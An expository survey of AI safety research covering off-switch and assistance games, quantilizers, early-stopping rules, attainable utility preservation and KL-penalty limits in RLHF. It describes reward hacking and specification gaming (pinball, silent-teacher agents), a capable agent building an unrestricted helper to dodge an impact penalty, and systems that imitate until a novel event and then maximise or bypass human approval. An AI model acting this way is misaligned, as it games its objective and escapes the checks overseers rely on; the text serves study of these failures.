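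Their machines usually failed mildly, by pausing or waiting for more information instead of carrying out the plan the person had rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but those machines had a correct model of the person and her possible objectives. The same reader thought human error mattered less than a machine's mistakes about how people err. If a machine has an exact model of when someone's answers are unreliable, it can still learn from them.

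*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a machine that chooses whether to act or ask a person. The off-switch game is a special case in which the person always checks and can only permit the act or shut the machine down. The machine learns from rewards when asking is worthwhile, so its deference doesn't require doubt about what the person wants, but is only as reliable as those rewards.

### Russell's defence and its limit

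Russell's side has a good answer to part of this. A machine that has learned people's preferences correctly has good reason not to defer, just as the car shouldn't take orders from the toddler. Shah makes the same point about fully updated deference. By the time a machine with accurate beliefs has nothing left to learn, it should know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so acting on its beliefs should turn out well.

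Russell proposes that the machine never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about what people want, so that it avoids becoming confidently wrong. It could begin with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly.

The defence fails if the true objective is outside the machine's prior. Updating only moves probability among the hypotheses the machine already has, so it can become certain of a false one. Suppose an assistant rearranges a woman's calendar. She likes this on weekdays and hates it at weekends, but the assistant considers only the hypotheses that she always likes it and that she always dislikes it. It also assumes that when she says whether she likes a change, her answer is wrong one time in ten.

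Over ten weeks the assistant makes one proposal a day. She approves all 50 on weekdays and rejects all 20 at weekends. Each approval multiplies the odds that she always likes the changes by 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. If the odds started even, they end at 9³⁰ to 1, or more than 10²⁸ to 1. The assistant is now practically certain that she always likes the changes, so it treats her weekend rejections as mistakes and stops asking.

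A prior that can expand should help here. The assistant expected about 7 mistakes and saw 20, all at weekends, so it has reason to consider a hypothesis that includes the day of the week. But she had to reject many proposals before the poor fit became visible. A far more capable system may be about to do something unlike anything people have rejected, and its hypotheses may still fit all the past evidence well.

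Including every possible objective may take too much computation, and Shah notes that it isn't clear how the method would deal with preferences that change. The machine can also be wrong about things other than the objective. In another of Carey's examples, it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the person will take "the action" and passes every test of its model of her, but then takes the bad action every time.

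### When the machine sees more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the machine has no information the person lacks. A far more capable system would be especially likely to violate this assumption, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. The paper still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the machine can ask questions without penalty.

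In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has a program that might delete them. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
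| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no on version 1.0, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then average 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs the older kind of program without asking and asks only about the newer kind. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is rational, because she can't see which kind of program she is approving.

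Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows about the situation. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, including their preferences, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the best assistant defer less often. Designers therefore can't assume that a more open system will be easier to stop.

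None of this harms the person inside the model, where both players aim at her true payoff and know the rules. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that deferring to her can still conflict with her interests. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case where the machine asks about a plan it already knows to be good. The person can't see the machine's information, so she may shut down the plan, and asking also reduces the payoff. Outside the model, she would have to trust that a machine that bypassed her had a good reason she couldn't see.

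### Assistance games at scale

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the person be rational, but earlier work still used fewer than 20 possible goals.

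*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants in a game where they help someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person wants. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, produced assistants that built between 0 and 7 per cent of the house. The paper's own method, also called AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, its assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent.

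Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make a machine more useful, and that researchers can solve much larger assistance games than they once thought. It is weaker evidence about safety. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited the task. The experiments measured help with building but didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown when it disagreed. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own correct blocks might stop the player from building so that it could place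 the blocks itself.

A smaller game shows how much the prior can matter. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and each has one block left. The shape she wants needs both blocks at the side, while the other possible shape needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. She places hers at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting alone expects someone who wanted the other shape to do this half the time. If it gave her true goal a prior probability of b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b).

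If b was below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot places its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had placed hers on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, and the shape would still have been wrong. She cannot correct the robot, however rational it believes her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this with a robot that assumes she is choosing her move to inform it. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the other shape would have placed her block on top, so the robot can infer her goal from a block at the side, whatever it believed before. They prove that, as the person's choices approach perfect rationality, this works in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. But the robot must still consider her goal possible, and she can only signal a goal if she knows which action will achieve it.

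Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task drawn from a large collection, the assistant would have to find out what the task was, and a third model, given the task, would judge the result. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, and would often do better by asking questions. But the judge's score would only be a proxy for how well the assistant had done the task, and an assistant far more capable than the judge might learn to fool the judge instead.

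## Quantilizers, early stopping and impact penalties

An assistant that is unsure what people want still searches as hard as it can for the best action given its beliefs. Some researchers would instead accept a flawed objective and limit the search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers the intuition that finding a way to hack a reward takes more optimisation pressure than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. If so, a system that optimises less will find the wanted behaviour without finding the hack.

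The oldest design of this kind is the satisficer, which takes the first action that scores above some threshold. This rule allows extreme actions. For example, building a second machine that maximises the score would be an effective way to exceed almost any threshold.

### Drawing from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to avoid this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. Designers choose a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each is. The system ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to its base probability. When q = 1, it samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser restricted to actions the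 base distribution includes.

A maximiser told to make money on the stock market would cause a crash if that made more money. A quantilizer based on the behaviour of human traders would rarely do so, because human traders rarely attempt trades that would cause one. It would also be unlikely to build a maximiser, since human traders rarely try to.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest by at most 1/q, so its probability Q(a) of taking any action satisfies

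Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For a system that picks from the top 10 per cent, it is at most 10 times as high, and for one that picks from the top 1 per cent, at most 100 times.

No other rule with this guarantee can get a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Such a rule can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because a cost that fell only on that action would then break the bound. The rule therefore scores highest by giving the top-ranked action this maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

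The proof doesn't depend on who ranks the actions or how well, so the bound is the same for a system that finds every flaw in the proxy as for a much less capable one. This makes the guarantee unusually relevant to systems far more capable than their designers. The designers also don't need to know what the harms are.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n samples, so the chance of returning it is at most n times its base probability. The expected harm from choosing the best of 100 answers is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from taking the first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version that first removes the answers a learned safety filter rejects, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, an unsafe answer that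 had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one. Keeping selection close to the base policy limits this amplification, but it can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter lets through.

### How selective a quantilizer should be

Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and its overestimates average at most k across the base distribution. Overestimates are a cost, so for a quantilizer they average at most k/q. Its true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and designers can choose the q that makes this figure highest. If proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01, the figures are:

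| Share of actions kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

The best q here is about 3 per cent. A smaller q raises the proxy score only a little and soon loses the guarantee. If no q guarantees more value than doing nothing, the system should do nothing.

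This calculation requires that the designers know k and that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the proxy can underrate actions by only a limited amount, the guarantee is weaker but still holds. If the proxy can overrate or underrate actions without limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and the safest strategy is to copy the base distribution.

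Ordinary actions can have hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms, and a quantilizer can lose those benefits. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions each do 1,000 units of good that the proxy doesn't count, and the other half each do 1,000 units of uncounted harm. The base distribution's average effect is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer that samples from the top 50 per cent does 1,000 units of harm every time. Its expected harm is only twice the base distribution's, which is within the guaranteed limit, but it has lost the benefits that balanced the harm in the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. This may be true of many ordinary actions once their distant effects are counted.

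### Risks that add up and steps that combine

Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous and q is 1 per cent. The quantilizer's risk of disaster is then at most one in 10,000 per decision. That may be acceptable once, but over 10,000 independent decisions at that maximum rate, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A person who made the same 10,000 decisions without a quantilizer would run a risk of about 1 per cent.

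The 63 per cent figure assumes that each disaster comes from a single action. Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful plan, and then the bound on each decision puts no useful limit on the probability of the whole plan. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Its base distribution is a coin toss, so no single choice can be more than twice as likely as it would be by chance. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as software, a million harmless trades could encode a dangerous program. That sequence of trades could be 2^1,000,000 times as likely as it would be by chance.

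Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans instead of single steps. In a smaller example of Taylor's, a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and its score is their sum. By default, it picks both at random. If it instead picks each number at random from the top eighth of choices, both are above 0.875, and a harm that occurs only when both are that high becomes 64 times as likely as it is by default. If it picks a pair at random from the top eighth of pairs, the same harm becomes at most 8 times as likely. The average score is then about 1.67, compared with 1.88 for choosing the numbers separately and 1 for the default.

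When a quantilizer selects among complete plans, the average improvement per decision falls steeply as the plans get longer. If 10,000 decisions have independent payoffs that add up, sampling from the top 1 per cent of options at every decision improves each by about 2.7 standard deviations on average. Sampling from the top 1 per cent of complete plans improves each by only about 0.027, because a long random plan rarely does much better than average throughout. A system that selected among complete plans would be about as safe as Taylor's theorem implies, but hardly more useful than the people it was copying.

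MIRI's summary mentions a compromise called targeted impact, in which designers require the system to have low impact only in a domain they specify. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to decision problems with many steps in 2018. Other researchers have since worked on "aspiration-based" designs, which try to satisfy a goal without overdoing it.

### A base distribution that is safe and useful

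All of a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, analyses quantilizing over a uniform distribution, where every outcome is equally likely. A simple case shows why that distribution is a poor choice. Suppose a machine can bring about ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to stay switched on. For a goal picked at random, the quantilizer brings about one of those nine outcomes nine times in ten, whatever q is. Modelling the base distribution on human behaviour helps because people rarely do most of the things a powerful machine could do.

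For the same reason, copying people limits what the machine can achieve. Suppose one human attempt in a million at some engineering problem succeeds. To find a successful design reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then only caps its risk at a million times the base risk. If one human attempt in a million would also be disastrous, the guarantee is worthless. A quantilizer is therefore both safe and useful only where disasters are much rarer in the base distribution than the successes people want. This is plausible for everyday office work but hard to check for tasks that no one has ever managed, which are the main reason for wanting a far more capable system.

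A large language model is an obvious candidate for the base distribution because it imitates human writing. Adam Jermyn considered this in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) and was doubtful. Asking the model to imitate very capable agents produces a riskier set of actions, possibly including those of deceptive agents. Quantilizing also adds little optimisation for the number of samples it needs. Sampling from the top thousandth adds about 10 bits and takes roughly a thousand samples, while 20 bits would take about a million. Jermyn thought that developers would probably do better by training a bigger model for longer.

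### Tests on small problems

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues put agents in a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. One further tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent almost all its time on this false tile. A quantilizing agent earned about as much apparent reward and much more true reward, though its results varied much more. This is what we should expect from an agent that chooses at random among tiles that look good, since four of the five best-looking tiles are good when there are four goal tiles, but only one of two when there is one.

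Carey's tests were more demanding because the quantilizers had to learn from human demonstrations. In each of three simulated tasks, the proxy rewarded something a maximiser could exploit:

| Task | What the proxy rewarded | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Being further to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
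| Play video pinball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy. They beat the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

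These results support quantilizing as a safer choice than maximising a bad proxy, but give little reason to prefer it to imitation. They also depended on approximations, since the networks had only samples of what people do and copied them imperfectly. According to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The LessWrong forum's entry on the topic, *Quantilization*, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

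### Why pushing on a proxy eventually hurts

Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping training early. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping point from geometry.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

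A walk across a fenced field illustrates the idea in two dimensions. Suppose the proxy rises fastest due north, and the true reward rises fastest in some unknown direction within 30 degrees of north. A walker who starts in the middle and heads north increases both, because moving in one direction also makes progress in any direction less than 90 degrees away. Once she reaches a fence, she has to follow the fence to keep increasing the proxy.

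If the fence runs 40 degrees west of north, she gains 0.77 on the proxy per metre. Even if the true direction is 30 degrees east of north, 70 degrees from her path, she still gains 0.34 in true reward per metre. If the next stretch of fence runs 70 degrees west of north, the proxy still rises by 0.34 per metre, but the true direction may now be 100 degrees from her path, in which case the true reward falls by 0.17 per metre.

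So harm begins when the search reaches the limits of what is possible and has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if training always takes the steepest available route, its proxy gain per unit of distance never rises. The path keeps turning further from the proxy's direction, which explains why harder optimisation makes a decline more likely.

They used small grids, trees and randomly generated environments to look for declines in a known true reward, with proxies at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 experiments. The effect was common in these environments, but most imperfect proxies didn't cause it. Agents that gave less weight to later rewards were less affected.

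### The stopping rule

If designers know that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, the rule is to stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be if nothing stood in the way. For 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the walker can follow the first fence, where she gains 0.77 per unit of distance, but must stop at the second, where she would gain 0.34.

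At that point, no true reward within the angle has begun to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance never rises along the path, this is also the point with the best worst-case true reward. If the gain sometimes rises, the rule may stop training too soon, but it still prevents the true reward from declining.

In their experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it protects against the worst reward within the angle, and the actual reward is usually a better one. In the field, if the true direction is 30 degrees west of north, the second fence is only 40 degrees away from it, and the walker gives up 0.77 for every metre she doesn't walk. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.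 They also suggest using it as a signal that the system needs more information about the true reward, which a narrow learner would use to decide when to go back to its users.

If designers set θ too low, the result can be as bad as unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements where available. But even a small angle between the proxy and the true reward can hide a fatal error. In the earlier railway example, the agent was right about all of the million switch settings except one, which caused a crash. If we treat the choice of a setting as a single decision, the proxy lies only about 0.22 degrees from the true reward. Designers who compared the two on 1,000 random settings would almost certainly find perfect agreement and set θ to zero. The rule would then never stop training before the agent chose the crash.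 A bound of a quarter of a degree would have prevented this, but designers would have had no reason to choose it from the sample.

The rule also requires knowing how often a policy visits each state. Designers can estimate this by running the policy, but in a large environment the estimates require many runs and are noisy.

### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Quantilizers limit which actions a system considers, and the stopping rule limits how long it trains. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the system optimise freely but penalises it for side effects. Designers don't list the side effects. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

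R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i from then on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Driving through a vase earns a reward of 0.5 but cuts one of these scores to 4, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 6/30, or 0.2, and the total is 0.3. Driving round the vase is better, because it earns 0.4 with no penalty. Taking control of the building earns 0.8 but raises all three scores to 20, so the penalty is 1 and the total is −0.2. The penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses because a robot that becomes much better at achieving goals in general has probably gained power.

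In the gridworlds where Turner and colleagues first tested AUP, the agent avoided irreversible side effects and left its off switch working without being told to do either. They then tested it in SafeLife, a set of much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In these environments, patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and an agent can easily destroy them by accident. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, though its performance dropped modestly.

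Surprisingly, random goals work, apparently because breaking things and seizing things both affect many goals at once. But a far more capable agent optimises against the penalty as well as for the reward, so the penalty becomes another proxy. The agent could build a helper that pursues the reward, then restrict its own abilities to keep its auxiliary scores unchanged. The measured impact would be zero, even though the helper would be unrestricted.

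Turner did not think this formula would be adequate for superhuman agents, and he looked for versions that penalise an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal. He now considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying what a trained agent wants, since reward only shapes the agent during training. On this view, a penalty in the reward does not ensure that the agent cares about its impact, just as rewarding the agent in CoinRun for reaching the coin did not make it care about coins.

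*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on gridworld results. It tests leading language models in text versions of a standard set of safety gridworlds, without AUP or any other impact penalty. The models often earned high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective. In the test of whether an agent allows interruption, they scored well on safety only because they misunderstood the environment.

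### The case for a cap

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because its data are finite, its capacity is limited and training ends before it finds the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, so what the model pursues differs from what they want in ways nobody can fully describe.

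El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the harm from strong optimisation depends on how heavy-tailed the difference between the objective and the true goal is. Developers can't measure that tail because they can't write the true goal down. Maier and colleagues think harm is the plausible default, since the difference can grow along any dimension the objective leaves open. They add that a capable agent will tend to resist correction. The loss of control would be irreversible, so developers can't use trial and error to find how much optimisation is too much.

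The default is the weakest step in the argument. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they examined, although their result doesn't cover stronger searches or other kinds of objective. But the argument doesn't depend on harm being likely. If crossing the breaking point is irreversible and nobody can see it coming, even a moderate chance of harm is a good reason to stop short. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some optimisation can be better than either none or the maximum, which supports the general idea.

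Maier and colleagues suggest two ways to apply a cap. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or they could restrict a model's capacity so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes is some evidence against relying on restricted capacity, since limiting size would hardly have changed where the decline began.

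Early stopping relies on a system finding good behaviour before it finds the hack. But *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained in gridworlds, that were competent enough from the start to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one. Rewarding more varied behaviour didn't solve this, and a cap on training would have left the models with the wrong strategy.

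A cap also reduces capability, as the 10 to 44 per cent loss in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments indicates. Every capped system bears this loss, including the majority whose proxies would have done no harm. The loss may be larger for a far more capable system, since people want such a system mainly for the results that weaker optimisation can't reach.

Nobody knows where to put the cap, either. Maier and colleagues don't name a level, and their own argument explains why. Developers who can't locate the breaking point can't know how much margin they have left. The other methods depend on a different unknown quantity. For a quantilizer, it is the rate of disasters in the base distribution, and for the stopping rule, it is an angle. Both are easier to reason about than a breaking point, and designers can at least guess high, but they can check their guesses only in situations that people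 understand.

Competing developers may not comply with a cap on optimisation. A developer who exceeds it gets a more useful system if the proxy remains accurate, while the harm if the proxy fails may fall on everyone. An agreement would help only if the parties could verify compliance, which would first require a common measure of optimisation pressure. KL divergence, the obvious candidate, is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods, so a single limit would be too strict for one method or too loose for another.

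## Systems held close to human imitation

Language-model developers already routinely limit optimisation with the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps a system close to a base policy trained to imitate human writing. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, most RLHF training still used this penalty in 2026. But some developers have dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

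### What the penalty does

The system maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the answer's reward. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with 1/β as its power, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

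*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. The base policy gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward ranks the third highest. If the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 (invented figures), the penalty has these effects:

| β | How often the system gives the worst answer | KL divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
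|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 2% | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 3.1 | 0.47 |

With β at 0.1, the system mostly moves from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement. With a weaker penalty, it moves to the worst answer, even though the base policy rarely gave it.

### What a KL budget buys

Developers can also fix a total KL budget instead of choosing β. If the base policy shows some behaviour with probability p, making that behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). The policy that reaches this minimum keeps only the cases where the base policy shows the behaviour and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In the example, always giving the worst answer requires log 50, or 3.9 nats.

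| KL budget (nats) | Rarest base behaviour the system can make certain | Highest probability it can give a one-in-a-billion behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 in 10 | 0.7% |
| 1 | about 1 in 3 | 6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 52% |
| 20 | about 1 in 485 million | 97% |

The good news is that behaviour the base policy almost never shows stays rare, provided the budget is small enough. Behaviour it never shows can't appear at all, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. But "almost never" has to be very rare indeed. A budget of 10 nats limits an average, so a system can act normally half the time and do something that was one in a billion the other half. (A quantilizer limits each action separately, which rules this out.)

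Other measures of distance protect people less. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A system limited to a distance of 1 per cent could, one time in a hundred, do something the base policy never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the expected reward become more likely. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions designers want to prevent.

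### An imitation is not the person

The paper mainly argues that a KL penalty keeps a system close to a prediction of a trusted person, but not to the person herself. Training an imitation reduces the KL divergence of her behaviour from the imitation. This penalises the imitation heavily for ruling out something she does, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something she would never do.

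Suppose an imitation of a person gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action she would never take. Her behaviour diverges from the imitation by only 0.001 nats. A system that always takes the action diverges from the imitation by 6.9 nats, which is within a budget of 10 nats, but its divergence from her behaviour is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation won't close this gap in new situations, even if the imitator is an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose such a predictor has watched a woman run a power grid for years. One hypothesis is that she will go on as before. Another is that she will do so until demand first passes some round number, and will then do whatever maximises the reward.

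The two hypotheses make identical predictions until demand passes that number, so no evidence before then can favour either, even though anyone who knew her would dismiss the second. The predictor gives the second a lower probability only because it is longer. If it needs 30 more bits of program, it is about a billionth as probable as the first. A system that behaves as the second hypothesis predicts therefore incurs a one-time penalty of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

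The theorem generalises this. Let U be the reward the system maximises, E a kind of event that has just happened for the first time, and K(·) the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. For any target below the highest achievable reward, some policy exceeds the target and has a KL divergence from the imitation of at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(n) + d bits

The number n is the target multiplied by the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and the program uses it to determine when to stop searching for a better policy. The constant d covers the code for the search.

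None of these terms depends on how long the system goes on maximising. If they add up to 200 bits (an invented figure) and the system takes a million further actions, the divergence averages 0.0002 bits per action. A developer who looked only at that average would see almost no departure from human behaviour.

More training data also helps little. It can make the simplest events familiar, which raises K(E), but new simple events keep occurring. After a trillion steps, the quadrillionth is still to come, and it takes only a few more characters to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A system can imitate people until such an event, using none of its budget, and then start maximising.

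The result is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is bad for people, which Cohen and colleagues assume, partly because of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They acknowledge that the ideal predictor is not a realistic machine-learning algorithm. This matters because a program that searches through all policies is short to write but would take impossibly long to run, so no actual network could include the hypothesis that a person will start running it. A weaker claim could still hold: real networks leave room for simple behaviour that people would not choose, and optimisation finds it.

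### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this claim with an agent that played a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. A separate model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent tried to maximise the total before the transcript reached 256 tokens.

An ordinary KL penalty on each token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

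The agents learned to say nothing, after which the student tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the transcript. Agents with 10 nats had too few to make this change, and they fell silent less reliably. Both used most of their nats in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral predicts more of them.

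In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time. It chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents 82 per cent of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Developers should therefore limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

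Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents diverged further from real teachers than from Mixtral. However, this is a guess about human conversations that the experiment didn't measure. The experiment also didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple anyway. It still supports the claim that optimisation can push an imitator into a simple, unhelpful habit with little KL divergence from the original imitation.

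A reader in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* doubted that the penalty constrains a model's long-term plans. He thought it mostly keeps sentences natural, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that end by recommending blatant reward hacking. The theorem gives some support to this worry, since a system may need only a few unlikely choices to begin a plan and can then continue with text that looks normal. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole, but added that someone would need to test whether harmful plans have unusual summaries.

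### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps every model of the person that is still plausible enough given what it has seen. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability.

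Suppose two equally plausible models predict what an operator will do next:

| Action | First model | Second model | Ordinary imitation (average) | Cautious imitation (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Reduce the load | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Disable an alarm | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Ask the operator | – | – | – | 30% |

If the first model is correct, she would never disable the alarm. A system held close to the ordinary imitation could still disable it every time while diverging from that imitation by only 1.9 nats. A system held close to the cautious imitation could not disable it under any finite limit on divergence.

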